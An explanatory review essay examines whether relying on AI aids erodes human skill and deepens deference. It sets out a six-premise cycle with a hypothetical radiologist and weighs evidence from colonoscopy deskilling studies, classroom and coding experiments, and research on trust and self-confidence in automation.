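# How handing decisions to AI systems can erode skill and deepen deference

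## What deskilling and deference are, and how they could feed each other

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Deference to an AI system means adopting the system's judgement in place of one's own, including where the two conflict. Researchers in medicine, education and industrial automation worry that each could feed the other, because people who hand work to a system may get worse at it, trust themselves less, and so hand over more. Most of the evidence concerns single steps in this sequence, and there is much less for the sequence as a whole.

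### A year of reading scans with an AI aid

A hypothetical radiologist has read screening mammograms for fifteen years. In January her hospital installs an AI aid that sorts the scans by risk and proposes a rating for each. At first she reads every scan herself before looking at the aid's rating. By spring she lets the aid clear the low-risk pile and only glances at those images. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that she could have done or made herself. She also starts to book more patients because she assumes the aid will flag whatever matters. That is reliance, a looser word for any behaviour that counts on the system working. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of generative AI, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour that trust influences. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley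 call overreliance on automation "misuse", and it can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions.

In June she notices a faint distortion that she would normally call suspicious. The aid rates the scan benign, and she defers to it by signing the scan off as benign. Recalling the patient would have been an override, a decision to go against the system's recommendation. Delegation doesn't have to involve this kind of conflict, because she forms no opinion of her own on the scans she barely looks at.

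Deference is also hard to see from outside. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) borrows a philosophical distinction between treating an AI output as one more piece of evidence and treating it as an authority that pre-empts the clinician's own reasoning. A radiologist who weighs the benign rating against the distortion and changes her mind signs the same form as one who stopped thinking when the rating appeared, so counting how often clinicians accept the aid's advice will not distinguish the two.

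In December a software fault takes the aid offline for a week. The radiologist reads more slowly than she did a year ago and misses a small cancer of a kind she used to catch. Her unaided performance, or how well she does the task without the system, has dropped. If lack of practice explains the drop, this is deskilling. A trainee who arrived after the aid did never learned to find these cancers, because the aid always found them first. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, call this never-skilling, the failure to develop an essential competence. They also describe mis-skilling, in which the AI's errors or biases reinforce incorrect behaviour. This would happen if the aid kept overrating a harmless pattern of calcium deposits and the radiologist began to see danger in that pattern on her own.

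The terms are not quite settled. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) prefer "upskilling inhibition" to "never-skilling", and their term also covers practitioners' failure to acquire advanced skills. *AI In Dental Education* relays definitions that place never-skilling in the training years and deskilling among experienced clinicians. Greengrass thinks that division is too neat, which seems right because expertise is uneven. A senior doctor is close to a novice when she meets a rare presentation, and if the AI supplies the diagnosis before she has compared the alternatives, she may never learn to recognise the condition.

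A single unaided test cannot show whether a skill has faded or never formed, since the person fails either way. Greengrass suggests looking at the speed of relearning. Memory research finds that people relearn apparently forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the radiologist should recover quickly once she returns to unaided reading, while the trainee should have no such advantage. This prediction has not yet been confirmed for AI-supported diagnosis.

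Self-confidence is a person's estimate of how well they would do the task unaided. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of their own ability, or of the system's, matches the actual ability. Skill and self-confidence can each fall without the other. The radiologist's detection rate might drop by a tenth while she feels as sure as ever, or she might start to doubt herself even though her detection rate hasn't changed.

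Clinicians have described both changes. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed radiation-oncology staff through their first twelve months with a commercial AI system for planning treatment. A dosimetrist, the specialist who designs the radiation plan, described a change in skill: "I've gotten slower without it." A physicist described a change in confidence, sometimes doubting their own view even when they disagreed with the AI. Because these are self-reports from different people, they do not show that one change caused the other. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to build a plan from scratch, the dosimetrists took longer than they used to, but this was an informal workshop exercise.

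### One biased decision and a change over many

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. Researchers can measure it in individual decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, residents saw some cases with a wrong AI interpretation. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever a resident's rating or recommended management matched the AI's mistake instead of the correct answer.

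Advice that people believe comes from an AI can make them much less accurate when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because the AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings.

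None of this is deskilling, because the readers had the same abilities when they faced a wrong rating as when they had faced a correct one shortly before. The proposed cycle would develop in one person over hundreds or thousands of decisions. She would practise less, her unaided performance would drop and her confidence with it, she would accept more of the aid's advice, and the next round would start from a lower level of skill. To observe this, a researcher has to follow the same people for months and test them repeatedly with the system switched off.

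Deskilling and automation bias could each occur without the other. A reader might show strong automation bias on her first day and never lose any skill. Another might lose skill over a year in which she accepted the aid's reading only when that was sensible, because the aid was more accurate than she was on those scans. The second case matters because AI support often does improve screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by about 44%. Results like these give a hospital good reason to delegate, but they don't measure how its radiologists would now perform alone.

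The Dratsch experiment hints at the cycle, because experience partly protected participants against wrong advice. If skill is what protected the veterans, a veteran who loses skill might begin to respond as the beginners did. But the experiment compared different people, who presumably differed in seniority and in their willingness to contradict a machine as well as in skill, so it cannot show what happens when one person loses skill.

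### Bainbridge and the operator out of practice

The worry is older than modern AI. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's short paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at running the process by hand, and an operator who spends his shifts watching gets no practice at that.

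She wrote that an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Fine control and timing suffer most from disuse, so a formerly experienced operator may cause the same swings when he takes over. He then has trouble interpreting what he sees, because an odd reading could come from a fault in the plant or a misjudgement in his own last action. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual.

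Bainbridge made a parallel case for knowledge. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This problem is now called never-skilling. In a brief passage that applies directly to AI aids, she wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and gets no practice in thinking. The last irony she described is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

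*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and treats skill atrophy and over-trust as threats to human oversight. The problem may be worse with systems that produce judgements than with the automated plant Bainbridge described, whose operator lost the skill of controlling it. A radiologist who stops interpreting scans loses practice at the skill she needs to notice the system's mistakes.

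Bainbridge, however, described a one-way sequence rather than a self-reinforcing cycle: automation deprives operators of practice, and they then bungle the takeover. She did contribute one piece of the later argument when she remarked that skill lets an operator know he can take over adequately if he has to. She also described operators whom automation had not made deferential. At one automated plant, the night operators went back to running the process by hand unless managers stayed on site.

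### The argument in six premises

Later writers come closer to describing a full loop. Natali and colleagues found that some papers on medical deskilling treat over-reliance on AI as its cause, while others treat it as a consequence. If both are right, deskilling and over-reliance feed each other. Their review doesn't prove this, because the papers it covers are largely interview studies, conceptual reviews and opinion pieces, and they report a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) explicitly describes a cycle in education, in which students who offload their reasoning make less effort, overtrust the system, lose confidence in their own abilities and grow more dependent on it. The paper finds several of these links in students' reflections, which record what students think is happening to them.

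Set out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Delegation reduces practice.
2. Less practice lowers skill.
3. Lower skill lowers self-confidence.
4. Lower self-confidence raises deference.
5. More deference means more delegation.
6. Nothing else offsets these effects.

If all six hold, the radiologist starts her second year delegating more than she did in her first, and the same steps repeat.

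A side premise is that people may find it uncomfortable to reject an AI system's advice. Some systems have a perceived stake, meaning that something of their own, such as feelings, effort, reputation or gain, seems to be at stake when people decide whether to follow their advice. Overriding such a system may feel like insulting it. Insinuation anxiety is the worry that rejecting advice will read as an accusation that the adviser is biased or untrustworthy. If people feel this towards an AI system, they will defer more at any given level of self-confidence. That would strengthen premise 4, though the cycle could run without this side premise.

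The limited indirect evidence here does not favour a large effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, even though a human expert has a reputation to lose, which might have made the expert's advice more influential. However, the experiment compared sources of advice and did not set out to vary the stake. Reading advice attributed to an expert is also very different from having a colleague wait for an answer.

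### Where the argument could break

The claims that practice maintains skill, that skill maintains confidence and that doubt breeds deference (premises 2, 3 and 4) are empirical, and each could be false while the other two were true. Premise 1 is closer to true by definition, since the radiologist does not practise work she does not do. But it fails if she reads each scan before she looks at the aid's rating, or if she spends the time she saves on harder scans. One participant in the study by Ehsan and colleagues made at least one plan a week without the AI to maintain their skills.

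People might practise less without losing much skill. They may be able to maintain a well-learned skill with fewer cases, and Natali and colleagues note that AI systems can serve as training tools. Good tests are scarce. In the best-known one, a Polish study, endoscopists found fewer growths unaided after AI entered routine use, but the study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation. Surveys are weaker evidence still. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions, in its review of the evidence, that surveys taken at one point in time associate heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking but do not establish a decline. People who were already weaker at critical thinking may simply use AI more.

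The step from lost skill to lost confidence looks like the weakest of the six, because people would have to notice that they are getting worse, and AI use may hide this from them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. Greengrass reports a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI, even when their answer had gone from correct to incorrect, and the rise was unjustified in about a third of cases. These studies show that confidence can change independently of performance, but neither was designed to follow people through a loss of skill,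 so they do not refute premise 3.

Suppose, then, that the radiologist becomes less skilled but more confident. The cycle as stated stops at premise 3, and she may even override the aid more often, with less reason. But her deference could also grow without self-doubt. With less skill, she sees fewer grounds for objecting to a rating, so she disagrees with the aid less often and accepts more of its proposals while feeling entirely sure of herself. Refuting premise 3 would therefore defeat only the version of the argument that depends on self-doubt.

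Doubt doesn't have to lead to deference either. An unsure radiologist can ask a colleague, or work under a rule that sends every disagreement to a second human reader. Workload can also affect whether people override a system. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that men left most assignment decisions to a computer when their workload was light and overruled it much more often when it was heavy.

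Premise 5 is partly a claim about organisations. Giving way in a disagreement does not by itself change who reads the scan first. The radiologist could defer to the aid every time they disagree and still form her own opinion of every image. Her deference turns into delegation when she stops bothering to form one, or when her hospital stops giving her the time. In the hospital system that Ehsan and colleagues studied, a physicist argued for manual practice time, and an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when planning was 15% faster. That kind of pressure does not depend on anyone's self-confidence, and it can increase delegation even if premises 3 and 4 are both false. A researcher who saw only the increase might mistake it for the cycle.

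Unlike the other premises, Premise 6 asserts an absence, so no single study could establish it, and one strong enough counterforce would defeat it. For example, a conspicuous error by the aid might make the radiologist more careful for months, or her hospital might require regular unaided sessions. The sizes of the effects also matter, a question that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* formulates in equations. The effects must also occur in the same people. Studies could correctly find that endoscopists lose skill and that unsure students accept more advice, even if nobody in either group goes through the full loop.

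## Whether handing over work erodes skill

The first two premises are that people who delegate practise less, and that people who practise less become less skilled. Testing them requires measuring how well people perform without the AI system, because work done with its help reflects both the person's ability and the system's.

### Why assisted results mislead

Suppose the radiologist finds 80% of cancers by herself, and her aid catches 60% of the ones she misses. Together they find 92%. Two years later she finds only 70% by herself, but the manufacturer has improved the aid, which now catches 80% of the ones she misses. Together they find 94%. The hospital's results have improved even though the radiologist has got worse at finding cancers by herself, and its usual statistics don't show her decline.

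People who do better work with an AI tool's help have not necessarily become more skilled. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) argues that current medical AI builds skill because clinicians have to review each suggestion and then confirm or override it. Its example is a study in which radiology residents who used an AI tool to score lung disease made fewer scoring errors and agreed with one another more. But the residents had the tool's help when they gave those scores, and an accurate tool would have produced the same improvement even if they had learned nothing from it.

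Assisted results can also make people look less able than they are. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did management-consulting tasks. On one problem that the researchers knew was beyond the AI's abilities, people with the AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than people without it. Like the mammogram readers in the Dratsch experiment, the people with the AI may have followed bad advice without having lost any ability.

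To find out whether handing work to an AI system erodes skill, researchers have to test people without the system. Even then, a low score might reflect lost skill, skill that never formed, or less effort. To tell these apart, a study needs a measurement of the same people before they started using the AI, a comparison group that never used it, and some way to separate effort from ability. It also has to run long enough that a skill could plausibly fade.

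### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to this rate when doctors who regularly use AI work without it.

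Between late November and mid-December 2021, four Polish centres installed a system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, doctors worked with or without the system depending on the date of the examination. The researchers later used the records to compare unassisted examinations from about the three months before installation with those from about the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. This left 1,443 unassisted examinations, 795 before and 648 after, by 19 endoscopists. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

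Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and it appeared at all four centres.

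The study can look stronger than it is because it sits inside a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, which supports a comparison between the two during the same winter. But all the doctors worked with AI, so the researchers could estimate the effect of exposure only by comparing the doctors with their own earlier results. Anything else that changed between September and March could have contributed to any difference.

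### What else changed that winter

The two groups of patients differed slightly in age and sex. The later group was younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would tend to lower the detection rate because older people have more adenomas. It also included more men (45.4%, compared with 38.0%), which would tend to raise the rate. The adjustment for age was crude because it only separated patients under 60 from everyone else.

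For more than a third of the patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination, and detection rates can vary with the reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in a Norwegian trial found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56.4% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 29.7% of patients with symptoms. If Polish patients are similar, raising the share of patients with symptoms by five percentage points and lowering the share under surveillance by the same amount would reduce the detection rate by little more than one point. The mix of patients would have to change a great deal to explain the whole drop.

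Workload may also explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this increase might have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. But these figures leave out the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, or not at all. The obvious way to check whether doctors were rushed is to look at how long they spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, known as withdrawal time, but Budzyń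 and colleagues did not have this data.

The researchers also could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of season, because the first period fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter. Every centre in the study had installed AI, so they could not check whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

In a supplementary result from the same winter, doctors working with the AI switched on found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations. This is also below the autumn rate, though chance could explain the difference. Detection may have fallen both with and without the AI because the patients or the working conditions had changed for the worse. It may also have fallen because the doctors had become less observant and the AI made up for only part of the loss, which is the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour. They add that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits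 of AI, because the unassisted doctors in those trials had also been working with it.

It is unclear how much the drop would have harmed patients. The average number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination was almost the same in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063. The doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

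### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, it is doubtful that this was deskilling, because the doctors had not stopped practising. Among the examinations the study counted, they performed 795 without help in the first period and 648 in the second, a reduction of less than a fifth. It would be surprising if so small a loss of practice over three months had lowered such experienced specialists' detection rate by a fifth. Osmani also doubted that the doctors could lose skill so fast, and wondered whether they had changed their habits instead.

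Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is more about habit than practice. They suppose that doctors come to rely on the system and are then "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. In support, they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI was also being used to detect polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker on the screen might still search less widely when working without the system.

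People can do worse on their own after using an AI assistant, even within a single session. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 participants, all of whom had first solved a test problem. About half then worked with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away. Everyone did the last three problems unaided. The people who had used the assistant solved 76% of them, and the others solved 89%. Earlier experiments with math problems produced the same pattern.

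The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to read. The people who had used the assistant also skipped 8% of the last problems, which suggests that they gave up more easily. But giving up cannot explain the whole gap. If every unsolved problem was either skipped or answered wrongly, this group answered 16% wrongly, while the others left only 11% unsolved, including any they skipped. The former AI users may have thought less carefully, or just had less of a warm-up.

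The difference between habit and skill matters for the proposed cycle because a doctor who has slipped into searching less widely might correct this as soon as someone points it out, whereas one who has lost the skill would need retraining. The habit could also eventually erode skill, since a doctor who looks less carefully gets less practice from each examination, but three months of data cannot show whether this happens.

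Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. A lower unaided detection rate might then be a drawback of a sensible division of labour. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI breaks down or misleads them. This is a fair point, but the Polish study did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall or judged what they found, so it cannot show that they gained anything in exchange.

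Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating in their reply to the published letters, and that seems right. Sánchez likewise grades before-and-after comparisons as a signal that needs further testing, below a demonstrated effect.

### Norway and Japan

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues came closer to properly testing what happens when AI is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists all performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which Norway's quality registry uses as a stand-in for the adenoma detection rate.

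| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, roughly as expected from chance. The trial failed to replicate the Polish result, but it is fairly weak evidence against it. The confidence interval for the experienced group's final rate runs from about 23% to about 31%, so the trial can't rule out a drop almost as large as the Polish one.

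The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and the experienced ones then performed an average of about 170 unaided examinations each. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, any drop at the start of the last phase would be hard to see in an average over the whole phase.

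The AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them were reluctant to use it. If they ignored it, they delegated nothing to it, so premise 1 would not apply to them and their stable results would not count against premise 2.

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but the trial found no clear sign that they kept the improvement. Adjusted for differences between patients, their odds of finding a polyp were about the same in the last phase as in the first. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit or a modest harm. Their examinations in the last phase came, on average, almost a year and a half after those in the first, and there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved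 in that time without the AI.

Evidence from Japan is more reassuring about continued use of AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed colonoscopies at a single hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unassisted work, while those who started with low rates stayed much the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI.

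*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas than doctors working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter proposes that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. This concerns performance while the AI is on, so it is not evidence of lost skill. But it does cast doubt on the adenoma detection rate as a measure of skill, because a doctor could keep a high rate by finding many tiny growths while getting worse at finding the dangerous ones.

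### Students and programmers who learned less

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, experiments on learning include a group of similar people who did the same work without AI. Tsipursky describes a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised in the ordinary way, another used a chatbot that would supply answers, and a third used a tutor that the researchers had designed to make students engage with the problem.

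During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. Neither gain carried over to a later exam that all the students sat without AI. Those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as that group.

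The 17% is a difference between groups of students who were still learning the material. Those with the unrestricted chatbot seem to have learned less of it, but the result does not mean that anyone became worse at mathematics. Even "never-skilling" may be too strong a word for the result of one exam, since the students could have caught up later.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a similar finding among software engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers gave 52 engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

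This gap matters because an engineer who relies on an AI to write code needs to recognise when the code is wrong. But the trial, which Anthropic released as a preprint before peer review, also concerns learning. The quiz measured what the engineers had picked up from the task, and provided no evidence that they had forgotten anything they knew before. It also tested understanding, which is not quite the same as the ability to write a program without help. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, describes such workers as "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own.

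Both experiments support premise 1 more directly than the colonoscopy studies do. A student who copies an answer has skipped the exercise, and her later exam score suggests the exercise would have taught her something. The experiments provide little evidence about premise 2 as it applies to the radiologist, who learned to read scans long before the aid arrived.

### What the essay-writing study can show

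In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-discussed preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 54 adults wrote essays over several sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp to estimate connectivity, which is how strongly signals from different brain regions influence one another. Connectivity was weakest in the people who used ChatGPT. In a later session, 18 participants switched, with ChatGPT users now writing without tools and those who had written without tools now using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity than people who had been writing without tools.

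Connectivity does not measure how well somebody writes. Weaker connectivity could reflect less effort, a different way of working or an easier task, and editing a chatbot's paragraph is a different task from composing one. More brain activity does not always mean more skill either, since people sometimes need less of it for tasks they have practised thoroughly. Showing that the former ChatGPT users had become worse writers would require comparing the quality of their unaided essays before and after they used it. The study cannot make this comparison because they used ChatGPT from the first session.

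The switched session looks like a withdrawal test, but it had only 18 people, divided between the two directions of the switch. It also compared people writing alone for the first time in the experiment with people who had already done so several times, and who might have differed simply because they were used to the task. A single session also can't show that a change will last. The study is a reason to test whether AI use weakens people's writing, but it isn't yet evidence that it does.

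### When AI help leaves skill behind

The best evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a firm introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during live customer conversations. According to Tsipursky, agents with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

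The assistant sometimes went down, so the researchers could see how the agents did without it. Agents who had worked with it kept some of their gains during these outages. Less experienced agents also seemed to have adopted the stronger performers' ways of communicating. The agents' unaided performance in their real jobs improved, while the exam scores of the students with the unrestricted chatbot fell.

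The result comes from only one firm and one kind of work, and nobody randomised the outages. An outage also tests agents soon after they last had help. An agent may remember a useful phrase from that morning but be unable to handle a new kind of complaint a year later. Still, these agents got better, which is evidence against the view that AI help always erodes ability.

Part of the explanation may be what people do with the help. The support agent decides whether a suggested reply suits the customer, sees how the customer reacts, and can try again in the next conversation. A student who copies a solution does none of this. Tsipursky proposes a similar explanation but cautions that the studies did not test such mechanisms against each other. The mathematics experiment offers some support, because two forms of AI help with the same kind of schoolwork had different effects on exam results.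 But students who used the guided tutor did no better on the exam than those who practiced as usual. The tutor's design seems to have prevented harm without building any extra skill that the exam could detect.

A person's starting skill probably matters too. A new support agent can learn a great deal from suggestions that resemble what the best agents would write, while a specialist with almost 28 years of experience has less to learn from a marker on a screen and more to lose if she stops searching for herself. This would fit the Polish and customer support results, but the Norwegian trial fits less well. Its less experienced doctors improved with AI, and the markers showed them at once where to look, but they did not clearly keep the improvement. Either quick feedback of that kind is not enough to build lasting skill, or the trial was too small to detect what they had learned.

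Oettl and colleagues are more optimistic than this evidence supports. They argue that deskilling is a legitimate worry only when AI performs a medical task completely, and that current systems merely assist. But partial help can matter too. The mathematics students still had to do the practice and hand in the answers, but the chatbot seems to have removed the part that would have taught them. Oettl and colleagues also compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for more advanced work. That comparison fits best when people no longer need the old skill, and the radiologist still needs hers to catch the aid's mistakes.

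### How long the effects last

None of these experiments reproduces years of disuse, the condition under which premise 2 is most plausible. Lenharo mentions accountants who had forgotten how to do routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system that did not use AI. There is much less evidence about AI itself. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting the harms of reliance are.

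Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design would control for season and workload, because some doctors would work with AI while others worked without it in the same months. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will carry that loss into their period without it, and an analysis that assumes a fresh start would underestimate the harm. Researchers would do better to measure the carried-over loss directly, by testing doctors without AI on the first day after withdrawal and again several months later. A drop that vanished within days would suggest a change of habit, while one that lasted for months despite regular unaided work would be much better evidence of deskilling.

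## How lost skill and lost confidence lead to more deference

Suppose the radiologist has become worse at reading scans by herself. If self-doubt is part of the cycle, she then becomes less confident (premise 3) and so defers more to the aid (premise 4). Psychologists have studied something close to premise 4 since the early 1990s, and their results mostly support it. There is much less evidence for premise 3, and using AI often makes people more confident, which counts against it.

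### Trust compared with self-confidence

The classic account comes from John Lee and Neville Moray, who proposed in papers published in 1992 and 1994 that the operator of a partly automated plant compares his trust in the automatic controls with his confidence in running the plant by hand. He leaves the controls on automatic if his trust is higher and takes over if his self-confidence is higher.

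Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant that sometimes developed faults. Operators chose how much to rely on three automatic controllers and how much to do by hand. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control.

A fault affected the operators' trust for several trials, so Lee used a time-series model, which takes account of earlier events as well as current ones. The model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's individual bias, and it accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The same pattern appeared in another experiment with different faults, where the operators' biases also matched their general attitudes to automation.

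A simplified formula with invented numbers shows how this could work for the radiologist. Suppose she rates her trust and her self-confidence out of ten each month, and the percentage of scans she delegates is:

This month's percentage = 0.5 × last month's percentage + 10 × (trust − self-confidence) + 25

The first term represents habit, and the 25 is her personal bias. In January her trust is 7, her self-confidence is 8, and she delegates 30% of her scans. As long as nothing changes, the formula gives 30% every month. Then her self-confidence drops to 6. She delegates 50% the next month, then 60%, then 65%, and eventually levels off at 70%.

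She would delegate the same percentages if her self-confidence stayed at 8 and her trust rose from 7 to 9. So a hospital that sees her delegating more can't conclude that she has lost confidence. Her trust could also rise without any improvement in the aid. *Trust in automation*, a later review by Lee and Katrina See, describes people as forming trust partly through feelings and analogies, and partly by analysing how a system performs.

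Lee's results are good evidence that self-confidence helps predict how much people use automation, but weaker evidence for premise 4 in the form the cycle requires. Part of the variation that the model explains comes from operators' individual biases, not from changes in confidence. The operators were also choosing between manual and automatic control, which is delegation. The plant experiments don't show whether self-doubt also matters when people disagree with a system, though it is natural to expect that it does. A more direct test would randomly raise or lower people's self-confidence without changing their trust in the system, then count how often they deferred to it.

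There is also some reason for caution about experiments of this kind. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that a 2021 study with a simulated pasteuriser failed to reproduce the results of a related experiment by Muir and Moray. Muir and Moray's experiment dealt with trust and human intervention and did not test the comparison between trust and self-confidence, so the failed replication doesn't refute Lee and Moray's account.

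### Surveys of office workers and students

A 2025 survey found a similar pattern among people who use generative AI at work. Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This is roughly what Lee and Moray's account would predict, if critical thinking includes checking the AI's answers.

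The survey cannot show which came first. Confidence in the AI might lead people to check less, or checking less might make them more confident because they find fewer mistakes. The kind of task could also explain both the confidence and the lack of checking. Someone who asks a chatbot to alphabetize a list has good reason to trust it and little to think critically about. Self-confidence raises the same problem, because people who know a subject well tend to be both surer of themselves and better at spotting bad answers.

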